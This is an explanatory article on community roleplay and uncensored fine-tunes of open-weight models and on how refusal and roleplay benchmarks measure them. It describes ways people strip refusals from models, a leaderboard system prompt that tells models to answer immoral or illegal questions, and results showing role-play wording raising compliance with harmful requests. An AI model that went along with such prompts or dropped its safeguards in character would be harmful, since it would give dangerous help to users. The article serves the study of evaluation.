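# Community roleplay and persona fine-tunes as evidence on character and safety in language models

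## What are community roleplay fine-tunes, and in what sense are they an experiment?

A community roleplay fine-tune is a language model that hobbyists or a small group have trained further to play fictional characters better. They start from an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, and usually post the result on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. People use these models for interactive fiction, text adventures, companionship and a good deal of erotica. Many of the makers regard refusals as a defect because they interrupt the story, for example when a model playing a villain drops the role to recommend a helpline.

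People who work on AI safety mostly want models to keep refusing, at least when a request could do real harm. Both they and the people who make roleplay fine-tunes are interested in whether a model that gets better at holding a character refuses harmful requests less often, more often, or about as often as before. The fine-tunes can provide evidence on this because thousands of them are available online, as are the models they came from, and anyone with the hardware can run both and compare.

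### From pretrained model to assistant

A language model starts as a pretrained or "base" model, which its developer trains on an enormous body of text only to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. Training adjusts the parameters θ to maximise the sum of log p<sub>θ</sub>(x<sub>t</sub> | x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>t−1</sub>) over the training text. That objective does not favour a helpful speaker. A base model continues whatever text it is given, such as the opening of a recipe or a quarrel between two pirates. It refuses only where the preceding text makes a refusal likely.

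A language model learns to act as a polite assistant in a second round of training. The developer shows it example conversations in which an assistant answers questions, then usually has it generate several answers to the same request, ranks them, and adjusts the model's parameters to make the preferred answers more likely. Some requests are harmful, and for those the preferred answer is to decline. According to *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a census by the AI security company 10a Labs, developers of the major open-weight families typically include this safety training before release. Many also publish the base model, which hasn't gone through the second round.

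The assistant is often described as a character that the model writes by default, with refusing as one of its habits. If that is right, the model might no longer refuse when asked to play someone else. But refusal could also be more like a reflex triggered by the content of a request, whichever character is speaking, in which case changing the character should make little difference. Much of the disagreement about roleplay and safety is about which of these accounts is more accurate.

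### How people change a released model

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of criminal uses of open models, lists fine-tuning, merging and compression as common ways to modify an open model.

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset. Full fine-tuning adjusts every parameter. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original parameters and learns a small correction to them. The adapted model uses W + BA in place of a weight matrix W, where B and A are thin matrices that hold far fewer numbers than W. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 16 trains 131,072, under 1% of that. This saving makes fine-tuning feasible for someone with one or two graphics cards. In *When Models Meet Users*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) sorted 662 Hugging Face discussion threads by hand and found that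 fine-tuning concentrates on smaller models. None of the 38 models in their sample is a roleplay fine-tune, though roleplay hobbyists work under the same limits.

A merge combines the parameters of several existing models without any training, in the simplest case as a weighted average, θ<sub>merge</sub> = αθ<sub>A</sub> + (1 − α)θ<sub>B</sub>. The models must share an architecture, and they normally descend from the same parent model. Makers often vary α from layer to layer, choosing the values largely by taste and trial and error.

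Quantization, the compression method hobbyists use most, stores each parameter in fewer bits. A model with 13 billion parameters takes about 26 gigabytes at 16 bits each and about 6.5 at 4 bits, which fits on a gaming graphics card. The smaller copy behaves nearly like the original. Liu and colleagues found that people keep turning to quantization because they are short of graphics memory. Anyone chatting with a roleplay fine-tune on a home computer is probably running a quantized copy.

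Some makers use the same tools to remove refusals instead. Broadly, they either train the model on conversations in which the assistant always complies, or edit the parameters so that the internal signal that precedes a refusal no longer leads to one. Neither procedure teaches the model anything about playing a character.

### Cards and system prompts

The particular character usually comes from text that the user supplies when the chat begins, which hobbyists write as a character card. SillyTavern's *Character Design*, part of the manual for a widely used roleplay chat program, describes the parts of a card: a description, a short personality summary, a scenario, a first message that sets the style, and some sample dialogue. The manual's example is Aqua, a goddess who likes doing nothing and getting drunk. In her sample dialogue, she giggles, says she loves giving advice, and wants a drink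 in return.

A system prompt gives general instructions and usually comes before everything else the model receives. The default in SillyTavern's *Prompts* is little more than a request for the character's next reply in a fictional chat with the user. The program then joins the system prompt, the card, the conversation so far and the user's new message into one long text, which the model continues. The model receives its character only through this text.

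This affects how long a character lasts. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context. SillyTavern sends the description, personality and scenario again with every message, but drops the sample dialogue as the chat history fills the context. On older models, which had room for 2,048 tokens, a 1,000-token card used about half. Recent models have far more room, but the chat history can still outweigh the instructions. According to the manual, rewriting the system prompt changes little once a conversation has some history, because the model continues in the style of its earlier replies. This is why the manual recommends regenerating an unwanted reply and never carrying on as though it were fine. By the same logic, a model that refuses early in a chat, or lapses into compliance, is more likely to do the same later.

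### Three groups that people lump together

Roleplay fine-tunes, uncensored models and models with a trained-in personality have different aims, and a finding about one group may not apply to another. People discussing community models often treat all three as one phenomenon.

A roleplay fine-tune is a language model trained on character dialogue or fiction to play whichever character the card describes. *The Oscars of AI Theater* (2024), a survey of research on roleplay with language models, notes that this task differs a good deal from an assistant's, and it emphasises consistent character, fitting behaviour and an appealing portrayal. A roleplay fine-tune may refuse requests often or hardly ever.

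An uncensored model is one that someone has deliberately altered so that it seldom refuses requests. It may be no good at playing a character. Among 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that build on uncensored models, 10a Labs classed 37% as general chatbots, 16% as cybersecurity tools and 16% as document processing. Erotic roleplay and storytelling together made up 92 applications, under 6%.

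In the remaining group, a developer trains one fixed personality into the parameters, so that it appears without any card. Commercial assistants are mild cases, and researchers build stronger ones, such as a model that is sarcastic on every subject. These models should keep their personality when a user tries to talk them into another, whereas a good roleplay fine-tune should switch from Aqua to a grim detective as soon as the user loads the detective's card. Both kinds of model "hold a character better" than an ordinary model, but it would be surprising if they had the same effect on refusals.

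Roleplay and uncensored fine-tunes overlap. Venice.ai, a company that sells access to models, lists a product called Venice Role Play Uncensored, and many hobbyists want both qualities. The label on a model's download page may not show what its maker changed, so there is reason to check each model.

### Where the roleplay models came from

The earliest well-documented roleplay group, PygmalionAI, formed around Character.AI, a website where people chat with characters that other users have written. In December 2022, volunteers began using a browser script to copy their chats from the site so they could train their own model. *PIPPA* (Gosling and Dale, 2023) describes the chats that contributors agreed to make public, which comprise 25,940 conversations with 1,254 characters and about a million messages. Anime characters are heavily represented, which Gosling and Dale attribute to the community's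 tastes. PygmalionAI uploaded its first well-known model, *pygmalion-6b* (2023), on 7 January 2023, according to the model's revision history.

Users found PygmalionAI's next models, called Metharme, flat, and the models were sometimes reluctant to play particular scenes or refused outright. *Introducing Pygmalion 2* attributes this to improperly cleaned training data. Many hobbyists were training on text written by OpenAI's models, and the team had concluded, "If the data shows moral alignment, the model shows moral alignment." For Pygmalion-2, they removed all roleplay written by OpenAI's models. Posts from roleplay forums made up almost a quarter of the new dataset, and the team added stories, mostly erotic, and their own Character.AI logs. They kept up to 400,000 GPT-4 answers for general competence. Because the team changed the dataset both to make characters livelier and to reduce refusals,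 nobody can tell from the finished model which ingredient had which effect.

PygmalionAI trained Pygmalion-2 on the base version of Meta's Llama 2, which had not gone through the safety training given to the assistant version. According to the team, then, the refusals in Metharme came from the fine-tuning data.

Merges, which blend existing models, arrived the same year. On 10 August, Gryphe (2023) posted *MythoMax-L2-13b*, which became one of the best-known roleplay models. It blends two earlier Llama 2 models, one that Gryphe valued for its understanding and one for its prose, with a separate mixing ratio for each of its 363 blocks of parameters. Gryphe calls the technique highly experimental and the model good at roleplay and story writing, but offers no measurements. PygmalionAI soon remarked that many, if not all, of the Llama 2 models users liked best for roleplay were merges. The team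 worked with Gryphe to blend Pygmalion-2 and MythoMax into Mythalion, which its testers preferred to MythoMax.

A more recent family is Cydonia, by TheDrummer, a software engineer who took up fine-tuning in mid-2024. *Cydonia 22B v1.3 GGUF* describes version 1.1 as having "Less refusals" and being "a more evil v1", and version 1.2 as a creative boost. Much later, in *Cydonia 24B v4.3 GGUF*, TheDrummer announced much better roleplay but warned that the model might refuse more or take a more positive tone. One tester quoted on the same page had met no refusals so far. These are impressions from the maker and some fans, with no counts to support them. They suggest that roleplay quality and refusals can change in more than one combination, even within a single family whose maker wants to avoid refusals.

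### How many models, and how much roleplay

The fullest count available concerns uncensored models. 10a Labs searched Hugging Face for repositories published between January 2024 and early March 2026, using 43 strong keywords and 12 weaker ones, and also went through everything posted by 15 known prolific producers. That turned up 17,727 candidates. A language model, GPT-5, then sorted them, and 12,360 survived:

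| What 10a Labs found on Hugging Face | Repositories |
|---|---|
| Original uncensored models | 3,471 |
| Compressed copies of uncensored models | 8,164 |
| Merges | 547 |
| Datasets for removing safeguards | 178 |

At least 1,055 producers made the originals, and 61% of them published just one. Production rose from roughly 89 originals a month to roughly 338 after a tool that automated the work came out in late 2025. No human checked a sample of the sorting, so its error rate is unknown.

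A larger problem here is that the census found models by searching for words that advertise the removal of safeguards. It would miss a roleplay fine-tune whose maker never used such words, and it would include a hacking assistant with no character. MythoMax's page, for example, describes it as good at roleplay and storytelling but doesn't mention censorship, though the model also predates the period the census covered. The figure of 3,471 therefore can't be used as the number of roleplay fine-tunes, and no comparable census of those seems to exist.

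A second count of uncensored models differs because it uses a broader definition. Lin and colleagues traced family relations among 17,104 models and labelled 11,598 of them uncensored, meaning that they lack proper safeguards. These include Mistral-7B-v0.1, a base model with over 19 million downloads that never had any moderation to remove. The stricter definition used here covers only models that someone has deliberately altered, so it would exclude Mistral-7B-v0.1.

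The best figure on roleplay itself is a measure of usage from *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025). The paper analysed records from OpenRouter, a service that passes its customers' requests on to hundreds of models. Roleplay accounted for about 52% of the tokens that open-weight models handled there, and programming came second at 15 to 20%. The researchers never saw the conversations and relied on an automatic classifier, which had labelled a sample of about 0.25% of requests by topic using at most the first 1,000 characters of each prompt. They counted requests labelled as roleplaying games, adult content or creative dialogue as roleplay. The labels go back only to May 2025.

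That number leaves out much of the use of roleplay fine-tunes and includes a lot of roleplay that doesn't involve them. People who run a model on their own machine never appear in OpenRouter's records. Aubakirova and colleagues point out that small models are the ones people most often run at home, and most community roleplay fine-tunes are small. Much of the roleplay that OpenRouter did record went to general-purpose models. Roleplay and casual chat often made up more than two thirds of the traffic to the models of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. In December 2026 the top three models on OpenRouter's *Best Roleplay (RP) & Creative Writing AI Models by Usage* were two DeepSeek models and one called Hy4 flash, although that list ranks models by their total traffic and not by their share of roleplay. The 52% therefore shows that playing characters is a major use of open models, but how much of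 it involves a fine-tune made for the purpose is unknown.

### What counts as refusing, and what counts as staying in character

The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines, so a model that declines 150 out of 200 has a rate of 75%. Over-refusal is declining a harmless request, such as when a model playing a detective will not describe the crime scene. Researchers need to measure the two separately, because a model that declined every request would have a perfect refusal rate but be useless.

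Roleplay adds a kind of refusal that ordinary tests can miss. Suppose a user asks a village healer in a fantasy story for a working recipe for a real poison, and the healer answers that she swore an oath and will not break it. This is an in-character refusal, in which the model declines while still speaking as the character. A scoring program that searches for stock apologies would record it as compliance. A scorer could also make the opposite mistake and penalize good acting as over-refusal. For example, a proud knight who will not kneel to a usurper has refused a harmless request, but he did so because the story calls for it.

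"Persona coherence" is even more ambiguous, since people use it for at least three properties. Character fidelity is how well the output matches the character's description, such as whether Aqua sounds like Aqua. Repeatability is whether the model expresses the same character when a user starts a new conversation and asks the same questions, possibly reworded. Persistence is whether the character survives a long conversation. Anthropic's *Keep Claude in character*, an old guide for developers, warns that Claude may slip out of a role, particularly over long conversations or in older versions. Long conversations are common enough for persistence to matter. In the PIPPA data, half the conversations had 10 turns or fewer, but the mean was about 40 and the longest had 11,491.

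A model can have some of these properties without others. One that answers every card in the same cheerful assistant's voice is highly repeatable and persistent but has hardly any fidelity. Another might portray Aqua superbly for ten messages and then slip out of character. A claim that "coherent" models refuse more often, or less often, is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which property was measured.

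### The experiment nobody designed

In a natural experiment, researchers estimate the effect of a treatment that no researcher assigned. The standard example is the physician John Snow's work on cholera in London in the 1850s. Two companies piped water to houses in the same streets, and one had moved its intake upstream, away from the city's sewage. Snow compared deaths among each company's customers. He had not chosen which company supplied each house, but the households were otherwise so alike that the difference in deaths was strong evidence that the water was the cause.

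In community roleplay models, the treatment is fine-tuning towards character play. The control is normally the parent model, which shows how the model would have behaved without that training. The outcome is the refusal rate, so the effect is ΔR = R<sub>fine-tune</sub> − R<sub>parent</sub>, with both models answering the same requests under the same character card. Some outcome data already exist, such as the UGI Leaderboard's willingness scores. But ΔR measures only how the training changed refusals. Testing whether coherence is related to that change also requires measuring the change in coherence, ΔC, and checking whether ΔR and ΔC are correlated across many models.

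This setting is better than Snow's in one respect, because a model's parameters don't change over time. A researcher can download the parent model years later, give both models the same thousand requests, and repeat the comparison with another character card, which no one can do with a household.

A fine-tune should be compared with its parent, the model it was trained from. Pygmalion-2's parent is the Llama 2 base model, which had no safety training. Pygmalion-2 would presumably refuse far less than Llama 2's official chat version, but that difference wouldn't show that roleplay data destroys safety training. A merge has several parents and so no single baseline. A quantized fine-tune should be compared with a quantized parent, because otherwise the difference includes the effect of rounding.

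The setting lacks anything like the accident that sorted Snow's households. The makers chose their parent models and data, often with the explicit aim of reducing refusals, which is an obvious confounder. They also chose which models to release, so the ones that reach the public are those that pleased people who dislike refusals. PygmalionAI sent a series of candidates to human testers before choosing one, and TheDrummer describes reworking a model until it comes out right.

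### Four hypotheses

*Coherence and refusal trade off.* If refusing is a habit of the assistant character, then training a model to leave that character behind should weaken the habit. The training data should weaken it too, since fiction is full of characters who readily agree to do terrible things. On this view, among models fine-tuned from the same parent, those that play characters better should refuse less, and more roleplay training should lower the refusal rate further. Heavier safety training should also make villains blander. However, a model can play a wicked character faithfully without giving out dangerous information. A convincing poisoner needs menace and a motive, but the recipe doesn't have to work. If the trade-off exists, then, it results from how current models learn, and a different kind of training might avoid it.

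One possibility is that staying in character and refusing harmful requests support each other. A model that declines a harmful request for the twentieth time, after flattery and emotional appeals, is also staying in character, so a model that is good at keeping to a role under pressure may keep to its principles under pressure as well. If so, refusal rates should rise with coherence. The benefit should appear mostly late in long conversations and against persistent users, so a test made of single questions could miss it. TheDrummer noted that a version with much better roleplay might also refuse more often, which fits this prediction but is only an impression of one model.

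*They are unrelated.* Perhaps a model learns to play characters from one part of its data and to refuse from another, and the two appear linked only because makers tend to change both at once. PygmalionAI's account of Metharme reads most naturally this way, since refusals came in with one batch of data and the team set out to remove them by removing that batch. If this hypothesis is right, ΔC and ΔR should show no association among fine-tunes whose data contain similar amounts of refusing and complying, and good actors that refuse should be as easy to build as good actors that comply. A researcher who finds no association should still be careful about accepting the hypothesis, because a poor measure of coherence would produce the same result even if the hypothesis were false.

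*Whether fidelity to a character makes a model safer or less safe depends on the character.* A model that faithfully plays a scrupulous nurse should refuse what the nurse would refuse, while one that faithfully plays a poisoner may help with a poisoning. To test this, a researcher can keep the model fixed and change only the character card. Refusal rates should rise for some characters and fall for others, and the gap between them, R<sub>nurse</sub> − R<sub>poisoner</sub>, should widen as fidelity improves. The average effect over many cards could then be near zero even though each card has a large effect. A researcher who tests mostly villains would find a trade-off between fidelity and safety, and one who tests mostly heroes would find the reverse with the same models.

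## What do the leaderboards for uncensored models measure?

Testing any of these hypotheses requires refusal scores for many fine-tunes and their parent models. The best-known public source is the UGI (Uncensored General Intelligence) Leaderboard on Hugging Face, which gives each model a willingness score called W/10. Hobbyists use the leaderboard to find models that rarely refuse. W/10 is related to the refusal rate, but a model's score can change even when its refusal rate doesn't.

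### The UGI Leaderboard

One person runs *UGI-Leaderboard* under the username DontPlanToEnd and posts the scores as a data file. The project is still active, and users have recently asked the maintainer to test Qwen3.6-27B and a modified Gemma 4 labelled "OBLITERATED".

The questions are private so that nobody can train a model on them, but this also means outsiders can't see how many ask for something dangerous and how many are merely offensive.

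The main score, UGI, measures how much sensitive information a model has learned and will provide. In late 2024, it was an average over five subjects, with roughly 65 questions and tasks. The subjects were activities that people frown on, internet culture, uncomfortable statistics, offensive stories and jokes, and political controversies. A model could score badly because it refused or because it lacked the information. A large model that sometimes refuses might outscore a small one that never does. UGI is more informative about refusals when we compare a fine-tune with its parent, since both start from the same knowledge.

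W/10 used a narrower set of questions to test how far a user could push a model. At that time, a model lost points if it refused, departed from its instructions or added an ethical disclaimer. A model that answered every question correctly and then explained why each was immoral to ask could therefore have a high UGI and a low W/10.

W/10 now has two parts. Direct measures outright refusals, and Adherence measures whether the model did what the instructions asked, since some models avoid a request by doing something else without saying so. But a model can also lose Adherence points because it is bad at following instructions. If a parent model writes an offensive limerick with seven lines and its fine-tune writes one with the correct five, the fine-tune may score higher on willingness even though neither model refused. Direct is therefore better for estimating ΔR, the change in refusals between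 parent and fine-tune.

### What eleven questions can show

In late 2024, DontPlanToEnd asked users for advice on a new version of the leaderboard, in a thread called *Next Leaderboard Update Plans. Open to suggestions*. One user complained that W/10 scores didn't match experience. TheDrummer's Tiger Gemma v2 had only 8.5 although it seemed uncensored, while UnslopNemo v2, also by TheDrummer, had a perfect 10 although it seemed more censored. DontPlanToEnd found the mismatch hard to diagnose but said more questions would help.

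Another user, AphidHf, said that the W/10 values were all rounded multiples of 10/11 and inferred that the score was based on 11 questions, which would mean that one question separated a 9.1 from a 10. DontPlanToEnd didn't dispute the inference. The 8.5 quoted for Tiger Gemma doesn't fit, since the nearest multiples are 8.2 and 9.1. Either the first user misremembered the score or some answers earned partial credit.

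AphidHf urged DontPlanToEnd to publish a Wilson score interval, which is a range of underlying rates that are reasonably compatible with an observed proportion. If a model answers k of n questions willingly, then p = k/n, and the 95% interval, with z = 1.96, is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

For 10 willing answers out of 11, p is 0.909 and z²/n is 0.349. The centre of the interval is (0.909 + 0.175)/1.349 = 0.803 and the half-width is 0.181, so the interval runs from about 62% to 98%. The same calculation for nearby scores gives:

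| W/10 | Willing answers | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 of 11 | 74 to 100% |
| 9.1 | 10 of 11 | 62 to 98% |
| 8.2 | 9 of 11 | 52 to 95% |
| 7.3 | 8 of 11 | 43 to 90% |

AphidHf concluded that scores of 10, 9.1 and 8.2 were indistinguishable, but that a model scoring 7.3 was probably less willing than one scoring 10. Even the second conclusion overstates the evidence, because if two equally willing models gave 22 answers between them and three refusals fell at random among those answers, all three would come from the same model about 21% of the time.

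DontPlanToEnd was puzzled by the request and didn't see what the standard deviation would be of. The questions weren't a random sample, every model got the same ones, and the settings were close to deterministic, so a model usually gave the same answers when asked again. AphidHf replied by imagining another DontPlanToEnd who writes new questions on the same topics, and asked how likely a model that scored 9.1 would be to score 10 on those.

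AphidHf has the stronger argument, because people use the score to predict how a model will respond to their own requests, and for that purpose the 11 questions are a sample, even if not a random one. DontPlanToEnd is right that there is little random error in the statement "this model refused one of these 11 questions", but that isn't the prediction people need. The Wilson interval probably understates the uncertainty, because it assumes independent draws, but one person chose all the questions. Under deterministic settings, a model that would refuse a question 40% of the time with ordinary random sampling can also get the same result as one that would never refuse it.

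Of AphidHf's proposed remedies, adding more questions would help more than collecting eight answers to each one. Repeated answers would reveal the borderline cases, but not how a model responds to questions outside the test. With 400 questions, a model that answered 90% willingly would have a confidence interval of about 87 to 93%.

Asking every model the same questions helps when comparing a fine-tune with its parent, because a question that is unusually easy to refuse is equally easy for both. Averaging over hundreds of such pairs would also remove much of the noise in the individual comparisons, but it wouldn't remove bias from the choice of questions. If several of the 11 questions happened to cover one topic that roleplay data affects strongly, every comparison would be distorted in the same way.

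The leaderboard has changed since then. The maintainer had planned a test of models' political leanings, and the user SicariusSicariiStuff singled it out for praise in *The new leader is fantastic!* when the new version appeared. The maintainer had also planned to automate the testing, drop multiple-choice questions and measure intelligence with questions that give a model no reason to refuse. The intervals above apply to the late-2024 score, and a W/10 based on more questions would have narrower intervals.

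### Prompts, templates and compression

According to the thread, W/10 may also have depended on how DontPlanToEnd ran the models. At the time, the test used a system prompt that told the model to give whatever answer the user wanted, even to immoral or illegal questions. DontPlanToEnd said this usually made models more willing, but a few, such as Claude 3 Opus, refused more because they wouldn't go along with the prompt. W/10 therefore measured how a model behaved after being told not to refuse. DontPlanToEnd was leaning towards calculating the main score without such a prompt and showing a second W/10 with one.

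DontPlanToEnd suggested that prompts, templates and settings might explain odd scores, but offered no measurements. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of the chat template in *SORRY-Bench*, a refusal test with 440 harmful requests. A chat template is the set of markers that show a model where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Without these markers, Llama 2 and Gemma models complied with 7 to 30 percentage points more of the requests, while Llama 3 models hardly changed. Hobbyists often train roleplay models with a different template from the parent model's, so a tester who uses one template for both may be measuring the effect of the mismatch.

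They also reworded all 440 requests as role play, without changing any model's parameters. The share that each model fulfilled changed as follows:

| Model | Plain request | Change when worded as role play |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.2 | 67% | +30 points |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 68% | +28 |
| Vicuna 7B | 35% | +19 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 35% | +8 |
| GPT-4o | 30% | +5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16% | +4 |
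| Gemma 7B | 18% | 0 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 22% | −4 |

Mistral's model went from refusing a third of the requests to refusing almost none. A leaderboard that tests models without a character card could therefore give a poor idea of how they behave in roleplay, and the error would differ between parent models.

Compression is less of a concern. The late-2024 test used copies compressed to about 4 bits per parameter, and DontPlanToEnd's impression was that this had little effect on willingness. A user in the thread posted Llama 3 8B's scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice knowledge exam: 65.2 at about 8 bits, 64.6 at about 4 and 62.9 at about 3. These scores measure knowledge, so they don't settle whether compression changes refusals.

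### The UGI Index

Someone else has built a second ranking from DontPlanToEnd's data. The *UGI Index* is meant to help people choose an uncensored model that fits on their own computer, and its formula is

UGI Index = (3 × UGI + 2 × NatInt + Writing) × W/10,

where NatInt stands for natural intelligence and W/10 is the willingness score itself, from 0 to 10. The creator wants the top models to be knowledgeable, intelligent and good at writing, but "most importantly" obedient, and describes the formula as a personal rule of thumb.

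Suppose that two models both have a UGI of 50, a NatInt of 40 and a Writing score of 50, so the bracket comes to 280 for each. If one has a W/10 of 10 and the other a 5, their index values are 2,800 and 1,400, and the second would need a bracket twice as large to catch up. With a W/10 of zero, its index would be zero whatever the bracket. If the first model's W/10 dropped from 10 to 9.1, a difference of one question in late 2024, it would need about 28 more points for Writing to compensate. Refusals also count twice, because they lower both UGI and W/10.

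All of this is fine in a guide for people who want obedient models. But a high rank in the index isn't evidence that models which refuse less are better, because the formula guarantees that association even if willingness and quality are unrelated. Testing whether roleplay and refusal trade off requires a quality score that doesn't fall when a model refuses.

### Academic refusal tests

Researchers disclose more about the questions in academic tests. AdvBench is an early collection of harmful instructions that many later studies reused, and SORRY-Bench was designed to cover more topics evenly. StrongREJECT was a response to tests that gave models credit for useless answers. XSTest mainly measures over-refusal.

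| Test | What it asks | Who or what judges |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | Harmful requests, all worded as commands | A program that looks for stock refusal phrases |
| SORRY-Bench | 440 harmful requests, 10 on each of 44 topics | A small Mistral model trained on human judgements |
| StrongREJECT | 313 harmful requests | A language model that also rates how specific and convincing each answer is |
| XSTest | 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, and 200 unsafe ones that resemble them | Two people and GPT-4, in the original study |

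A typical harmless prompt in XSTest is a question about how to kill a Python process, meaning how to stop a computer program. According to the summary in Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest*, pairing such prompts with similar but unsafe ones reveals both excessive caution and unsafe compliance. This helps in evaluating roleplay fine-tunes, because a maker who removes needless refusals should improve the score for excessive caution without necessarily worsening the score for unsafe compliance.

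The choice of judge makes a large difference. SORRY-Bench compared automated judges with labels that six of its authors gave by hand to 7,040 model replies, marking each as refusing or fulfilling the request. It measured agreement using Cohen's kappa, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 100 is perfect agreement. The trained Mistral judge scored 81 and GPT-4o scored 79, but searching for refusal phrases scored only 37. The results in Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench*, which cover another safety test, still include phrase-search verdicts beside those of a trained classifier.

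A phrase search works especially poorly for roleplay because it misses in-character refusals, like that of the healer who cites her oath. Xie and colleagues count a reply as fulfilling a request only if it contains substantial content that directly assists with it, so they would count the healer's reply as a refusal. But their judge was trained on replies to single requests, and it may be less accurate on a refusal that comes forty turns into a story.

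SORRY-Bench and the old W/10 could also score the same reply differently. If a model explains how to commit a fraud and adds that fraud is wrong, Xie and colleagues count that as full compliance, whereas DontPlanToEnd would have deducted willingness points. The disclaimer makes little difference to someone worried about harm, but it may ruin the scene for someone reading a story. A fine-tune that only learned to stop lecturing could therefore score much higher on W/10 with no change on SORRY-Bench.

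A model's overall score also depends on the test's mix of topics. Only 10 of the 440 SORRY-Bench requests ask for sexually explicit content. If roleplay training made a model willing to write erotica and changed nothing else, its overall compliance rate could rise by at most 2.3 percentage points. On a test with a larger share of sexual requests, the same model would appear to have lost much more of its safety training. Results for each topic are therefore more useful here than a total, especially since developers disagree about what to refuse. When Xie and colleagues tested 56 models, the assistant version of Llama 2 70B fulfilled 12% of the requests and that of Llama 3 70B fulfilled 35%, without community fine-tuning of either model.

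### Willing answers that don't help

A model that doesn't refuse may still be useless to someone who wants to do harm. For example, a model playing a poisoner may give a convincing recipe that doesn't work. An AdvBench phrase search would count that recipe as a safety failure. SORRY-Bench is stricter and counts a reply as a failure only if it contains something that assists with the request. StrongREJECT gives a refusal zero and scores any other reply by how specific and convincing it is, but a convincing recipe can still be wrong. UGI accounts for accuracy on its factual questions, and in that respect it is closer to measuring real help than W/10 is.

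The confusion is worst when fine-tuning has damaged the model. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained four small Llama and Qwen models on harmless material, including school mathematics, science questions and reading exercises. They then gave the models 1,840 unsafe prompts from several tests and judged the replies with Llama Guard 3, a Meta model that classifies text as safe or unsafe.

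One training set was ARC, a set of school science questions that the models learned to answer with a single letter. After this training, the share of replies that Llama Guard flagged as harmful rose from 27% to 49% for the Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, and from 7% to 36% for the one with 8 billion. The researchers read the ARC-trained models' replies and found that many were incoherent, often just one character, and that Llama Guard had flagged many of these as unsafe. A model that answers a request for bomb-making instructions with the letter C has lost the ability to hold a conversation, but it hasn't given dangerous help.

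Other tests would score that letter differently. A phrase search would count it as compliance because it contains no apology. Xie and colleagues would count it as a refusal because it doesn't assist with anything, as they did with nonsense replies to encoded requests in their own experiments. It should lower the model's Adherence score on the UGI Leaderboard. So the same broken fine-tune could look dangerous, safe or unwilling, depending on the test.

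Coherent models still have some of this problem. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also trained models on Alpaca, a set of general instructions with ordinary written answers, and scored the models' responses with both Llama Guard and the SORRY-Bench judge. The models complied more often than they produced harmful text, so some of their responses were safe without being refusals. For the smallest Llama, the two measures often moved in opposite directions as training went on. The choice of questions could also reverse a conclusion. After mathematics training, the 8-billion-parameter Llama was less harmful than before on the SORRY-Bench requests but more harmful on a set from BeaverTails, another benchmark.

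None of these models was a roleplay fine-tune, and character dialogue is unlikely to teach a model to answer in single letters. But roleplay models can break in other ways. They can repeat themselves, lose track of who is speaking or drift into florid prose that never reaches the point. Merges carry a similar risk, since no training repairs the result. An evaluator could easily mistake a badly damaged merge for a model that has lost its safety training, or for one that has kept it.

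Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always reporting perplexity beside safety scores. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model, in their case the much older GPT-2, predicts a text, and they treat high values as a sign of incoherence. This would catch the stray letters, but it seems less suitable for roleplay. A pirate character who speaks in thick dialect may have high perplexity and still make sense. A model stuck repeating one sentence would have low perplexity, because each repetition is easy to predict. For roleplay fine-tunes, a person should also read a sample of the replies, especially those the judge classified as unsafe.

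## Do roleplay benchmarks measure whether a model stays in character?

Refusal scores need to be read alongside a coherence score. Researchers and hobbyists have built plenty of roleplay benchmarks, but these use terms like "consistency" and "staying in character" for quite different things, and few have been used to test the models that hobbyists make. The way a benchmark scores refusals can also make refusal and coherence appear to trade off when they don't.

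### How a score can create its own trade-off

Suppose three models each play the same smuggler, a character who could plausibly accept or refuse most requests. Each plays 100 turns, and in 40 of them the user asks for something harmful. Model A drops the character and refuses all 40 requests in an assistant's voice. Model B stays in character throughout and complies with every request. Model C refuses all 40 as the smuggler, saying that cargo like that gets people hanged.

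| Model | Refusal rate | Actual fidelity | Fidelity if every refusal counts as a break | Fidelity on the 60 harmless turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 60% | 60% | 100% |
| B | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| C | 100% | 100% | 60% | 100% |

A benchmark that treats every refusal as a break in character doesn't distinguish C from A. If h is the share of turns that ask for harm and r is the refusal rate on those turns, a model that otherwise acts perfectly scores 1 − hr. Here h is 0.4, so each 10-point rise in the refusal rate lowers the fidelity score by 4 points. Across such models with different refusal rates, fidelity and refusal would have a correlation of −1 solely because of the scoring rule. The UGI Index has the same flaw, since it multiplies quality by willingness.

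Scoring fidelity only on the harmless turns removes the problem, but it also hides the difference between A and C, which matters to anyone who wants a model that is both safe and good at stories. A benchmark can show that difference by recording how often a model stays in character when it refuses.

The bias can also run the other way. The *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026), which evaluates models that play characters in a game, gives separate marks for refusing pornographic requests, avoiding politics and holding to the character card when a user tries to manipulate the model. Separating these is sensible, but in the manipulation test a model also earns credit for keeping to "behavioral norms", so one that declines more readily may do better. Using that mark as a coherence score could make coherence and refusal appear to go together, again because of the scoring.

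### Word overlap with a reference answer

*RoleLLM* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2023) introduced RoleBench, a dataset of 168,093 sample answers in the voices of 100 characters. Nearly 90% of the samples answer general instructions unrelated to the character. In one, Hannibal Lecter is asked to count the fruits in a list, and he compliments the selection. GPT-4 wrote the answers to general instructions, and GPT-3.5 wrote the rest, which are questions and answers about the characters' lives.

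Wang and colleagues score a model mainly by how much the wording of its replies overlaps with the sample answers. Their measure, Rouge-L, is based on the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. The usual version of the score is 2L/(m + n), where L is the number of words in that series, m is the number in the sample answer, and n is the number in the model's reply.

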